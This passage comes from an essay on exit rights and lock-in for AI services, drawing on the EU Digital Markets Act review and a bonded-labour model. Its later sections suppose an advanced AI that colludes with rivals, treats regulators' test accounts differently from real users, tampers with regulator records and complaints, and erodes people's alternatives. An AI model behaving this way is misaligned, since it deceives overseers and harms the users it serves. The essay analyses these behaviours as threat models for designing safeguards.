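The EU's Digital Markets Act applies a similar idea to personal data and messages. At the time of the European Commission's April 2026 review, the law covered 23 services run by seven companies, including Alphabet, Apple and Meta. Since March 2024, most of these companies have had to let users transfer their data to other services free of charge and in real time. Meta must also let other messaging services exchange messages with WhatsApp and Messenger, so people can leave those apps without losing touch with friends who stay.

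The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) reports that more than 40 companies, mostly small or medium-sized, have used the new data transfers. New messaging providers have also entered the market. This shows that other companies can use the rules, but it doesn't show how many people have left a platform because of them, or whether those who stayed got better terms.

The law also requires companies to get users' consent before combining their data across services. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), which accompanies the review, more than 45 percent of users refuse at some companies, and up to 90 percent in some situations. Many people will evidently use a right if a well-timed screen gives them the choice. But the company designs the screen, and the design strongly affects their answers.

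Enforcement has been slow. By the time of the review, the Commission had opened seven investigations into possible violations. Two had led to fines (for Apple and Meta), one had closed after Apple made changes, and four were still open. Some respondents to the Commission's consultation complained that companies obeyed the letter of the law while using misleading designs. The Commission wants to make consumers and small companies more aware of what the law offers them.

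None of the 23 services was a cloud service or an AI assistant. Many respondents wanted the law to cover AI and cloud computing, but Kirkwood (2026) reports in *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* that the Commission will concentrate on enforcing the existing rules. It has consulted on how Android phones should work with AI services, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission publishes first Digital Markets Act review*. It is also investigating cloud services, as The Brussels Times' *EU Digital Markets Act ramps up investigations into cloud and search practices* reports. These rules may help someone leave an AI assistant that depends on a covered platform, but they don't yet give her a general right to move what the assistant has learned about her.

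### When banning a contract helps the people who would sign it

People may need better alternatives as well as an easier way out. Banning some contracts can sometimes create those alternatives, even though it seems only to take away a choice. *Bonded Labor and Serfdom* (Genicot, 2001) shows how this can happen with bonded labour, in which a worker takes an advance from a landlord and must work for him until it is repaid.

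In her model, labourers earn nothing in the lean season and a good wage at harvest, so they need to borrow. A local lender can't force a labourer to repay, but can threaten not to lend to him again. This threat works only if losing credit would hurt the labourer badly. If he could default and then live tolerably as a bonded labourer, the lender expects him to do so and refuses the loan. The landlord doesn't have this problem, because he can take repayment out of the labourer's wages.

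In Genicot's numerical example, the harvest wage is 2 and lenders need a return of 11 percent. Without bonded labour, a labourer would borrow 0.95 in the lean season and have 0.95 left at harvest after repaying. But if a landlord offers him 0.88 in every season, he could default on a loan once, keep his whole harvest wage of 2, and then live on 0.88 a season. He prefers this to repaying every year, so no one will lend to him. He then accepts the landlord's offer because he would otherwise have nothing to live on in the lean season.

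The labourer's participation constraint holds, and he is right to accept the landlord's offer. But he would be better off if the law banned the offer, because it is the reason he can't borrow. The landlord can stop him from borrowing without threatening anyone or interfering with the lenders, just by making the offer good enough that the labourer would have no reason to repay them.

A ban doesn't help labourers if harvest wages are so low that nobody would lend to them anyway. It can also hurt them if the landlord can't commit to his terms in advance. Labourers would then expect him to offer defaulters the least they would accept, so they would repay their loans, and lenders would trust them. The landlord would have to compete with those loans, and a ban would remove a useful alternative. But Genicot adds that the landlord might bribe borrowers to default. If lenders know that he would find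 this worthwhile, they refuse to lend, and he never has to pay the bribe.

Applied to AI, this is an argument for limiting contracts that tie a customer to one service. Suppose human accountants would train a shop's staff at a loss if they could trust the shop to remain a customer. If an AI company is always ready to take over the shop's accounts under a long exclusive contract, the accountants may not take the risk. Banning such contracts could help them compete. But if the shop could just as easily leave them for an AI service without a long contract, the ban wouldn't help them.

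### Four safeguards against an advanced AI

None of these studies tested a safeguard against an advanced AI, so applying their results to advanced AI is an inference. The table answers three questions about each of four possible safeguards.

| Safeguard | Can the AI degrade it? | Do people know of it? | Can they use it without the AI's help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal rights to leave and take one's data | Yes, by delaying transfers or making the data hard to use | Often only if someone tells them when they need it | Yes, if another service can collect the data |
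| Competition among AI providers | Yes, by colluding or by driving rivals out | They may know the names but not who is independent | Yes, if they can compare services elsewhere |
| Staff, skills and suppliers that work without AI | Yes, mostly gradually, as people stop using them | Yes, if they use them regularly | Yes, unless a supplier secretly depends on the AI |
| Penalties for interfering with alternatives | Yes, by hiding evidence or influencing officials | Victims may not notice the interference | Only if investigators can work without it |

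**Rights to leave.** The reform in the Emirates worked partly because workers no longer needed their old employer's approval to change jobs. A right to leave an AI service should work the same way, with the new provider or a public office starting the transfer. Otherwise, a user may have to ask the AI to help replace it.

However, her data may be only a small part of what keeps her. Suppose leaving would cost a company 50, of which 30 is the cost of moving its records. A portability law could cut the total to 20, but the AI might then legally connect itself to more of the company's systems until leaving cost 50 again. Regulators could set a target for the whole move, such as having the company's work running elsewhere within five days. An AI would have fewer ways around such a target, though it could still find some. Partial safeguards can still help, as phone number portability lowered prices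 even though it removed only one of the costs of switching.

**Competition.** Migrants gained from the right to leave because other firms wanted to hire them. A right to leave an AI service is likewise worth little if every other service offers the same bad terms. Even with real competition, people can get no more from an AI that doesn't care about them than their help is worth to it.

AI providers might also agree not to compete, as several models did in Andon Labs' simulations. Easier switching wouldn't necessarily stop them, and Lyons notes that in theory it could make tacit collusion easier to sustain. But each member of a cartel can gain by breaking it. If three providers each earn 10 from a cartel, and one could earn 20 by undercutting the others, it has a strong reason to do so unless they can punish it. Regulators could strengthen that reason by rewarding whoever reports the cartel.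 They would also need to check that the providers don't all run on copies of one model.

A clinic can protect its payoff from refusing an AI by keeping its staff in practice at working without it. Once they are out of practice, an AI with no competitors can charge the clinic more, as with the translator who could no longer earn as much alone. Suppose the AI could charge up to 80 a year in that case, but only 40 if the clinic spent 5 a year keeping its staff in practice. Spending the 5 would pay off even if the clinic never stopped using the AI, much as migrants' pay rose although they stayed.

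Clinics that don't spend the 5 can charge patients less, so competition may push the others to stop spending it too. Each clinic may also count on someone else to keep skilled people available. A rule that applied to every clinic would solve both problems. The clinics could instead share a trained team, but Genicot's model suggests this might fail if they relied on trust. A clinic that stopped paying its share could always fall back on the AI, so being thrown out of the group would hardly hurt it. The clinics would need a contract that courts could enforce.

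A backup can also fail without anyone noticing, for example because the laboratory that the clinic relies on has started using the same AI to schedule its tests. The clinic could check for this by working without the AI for a day and asking its suppliers to do the same. This would also give its managers a direct estimate of what they would get by refusing, without asking the AI.

**Penalties.** In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, employers coerce less when coercion is more expensive, and a penalty can raise the expense. If an AI company gains 40 by worsening a customer's alternatives and regulators catch it one time in five, the fine must exceed 200 to make this unprofitable.

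A regulator can punish only what it discovers, and a slightly worse recommendation or a slow transfer may look innocent. The regulator could reduce this problem by enforcing measurable results, as phone regulators did with transfer times, because it then wouldn't have to prove why a transfer was slow. It could also order a company to restore access before a case ends, as the Commission did with WhatsApp. But a fine deters an AI only if the AI, or someone who controls it, cares about losing the money. An AI that pursued its own goals might care more about losing its permissions or computing power.

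### When the AI can act on the safeguard itself

Today's providers can delay transfers, design confusing screens and lobby against new rules, but they usually can't alter a regulator's records or decide which complaints its staff will see. An advanced AI might be able to do both if the regulator also relied on it, and could then weaken several safeguards at once. For example, it could slow transfers, advise a rival to raise its prices and mark the resulting complaints as unimportant.

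A regulator that opens test accounts to measure how quickly the AI transfers their data could get misleading results. An AI that recognised the test accounts could transfer their data within a day and make real users wait a month. Test accounts could work well against a company that treats all its customers alike, but with such an AI the regulator would do better to ask a random sample of real users how long they had waited, using people and records that the AI could not influence.

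The safeguards also depend on one another. A right to leave is useful only if there is somewhere to go, and penalties for interference require investigators who can recognise it without the AI's advice. So the skills and records that one organisation keeps outside the AI's control also protect others. For example, a regulator that let its staff lose those skills would have trouble enforcing anyone else's right to leave.

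Even these alternatives would not protect people from an AI that could cut off their electricity or take over their suppliers. The clinic might run well using paper records instead of AI software and still have to close if the AI decided who got medicines. People would therefore have to limit the AI's control over such essentials while they could still refuse it.
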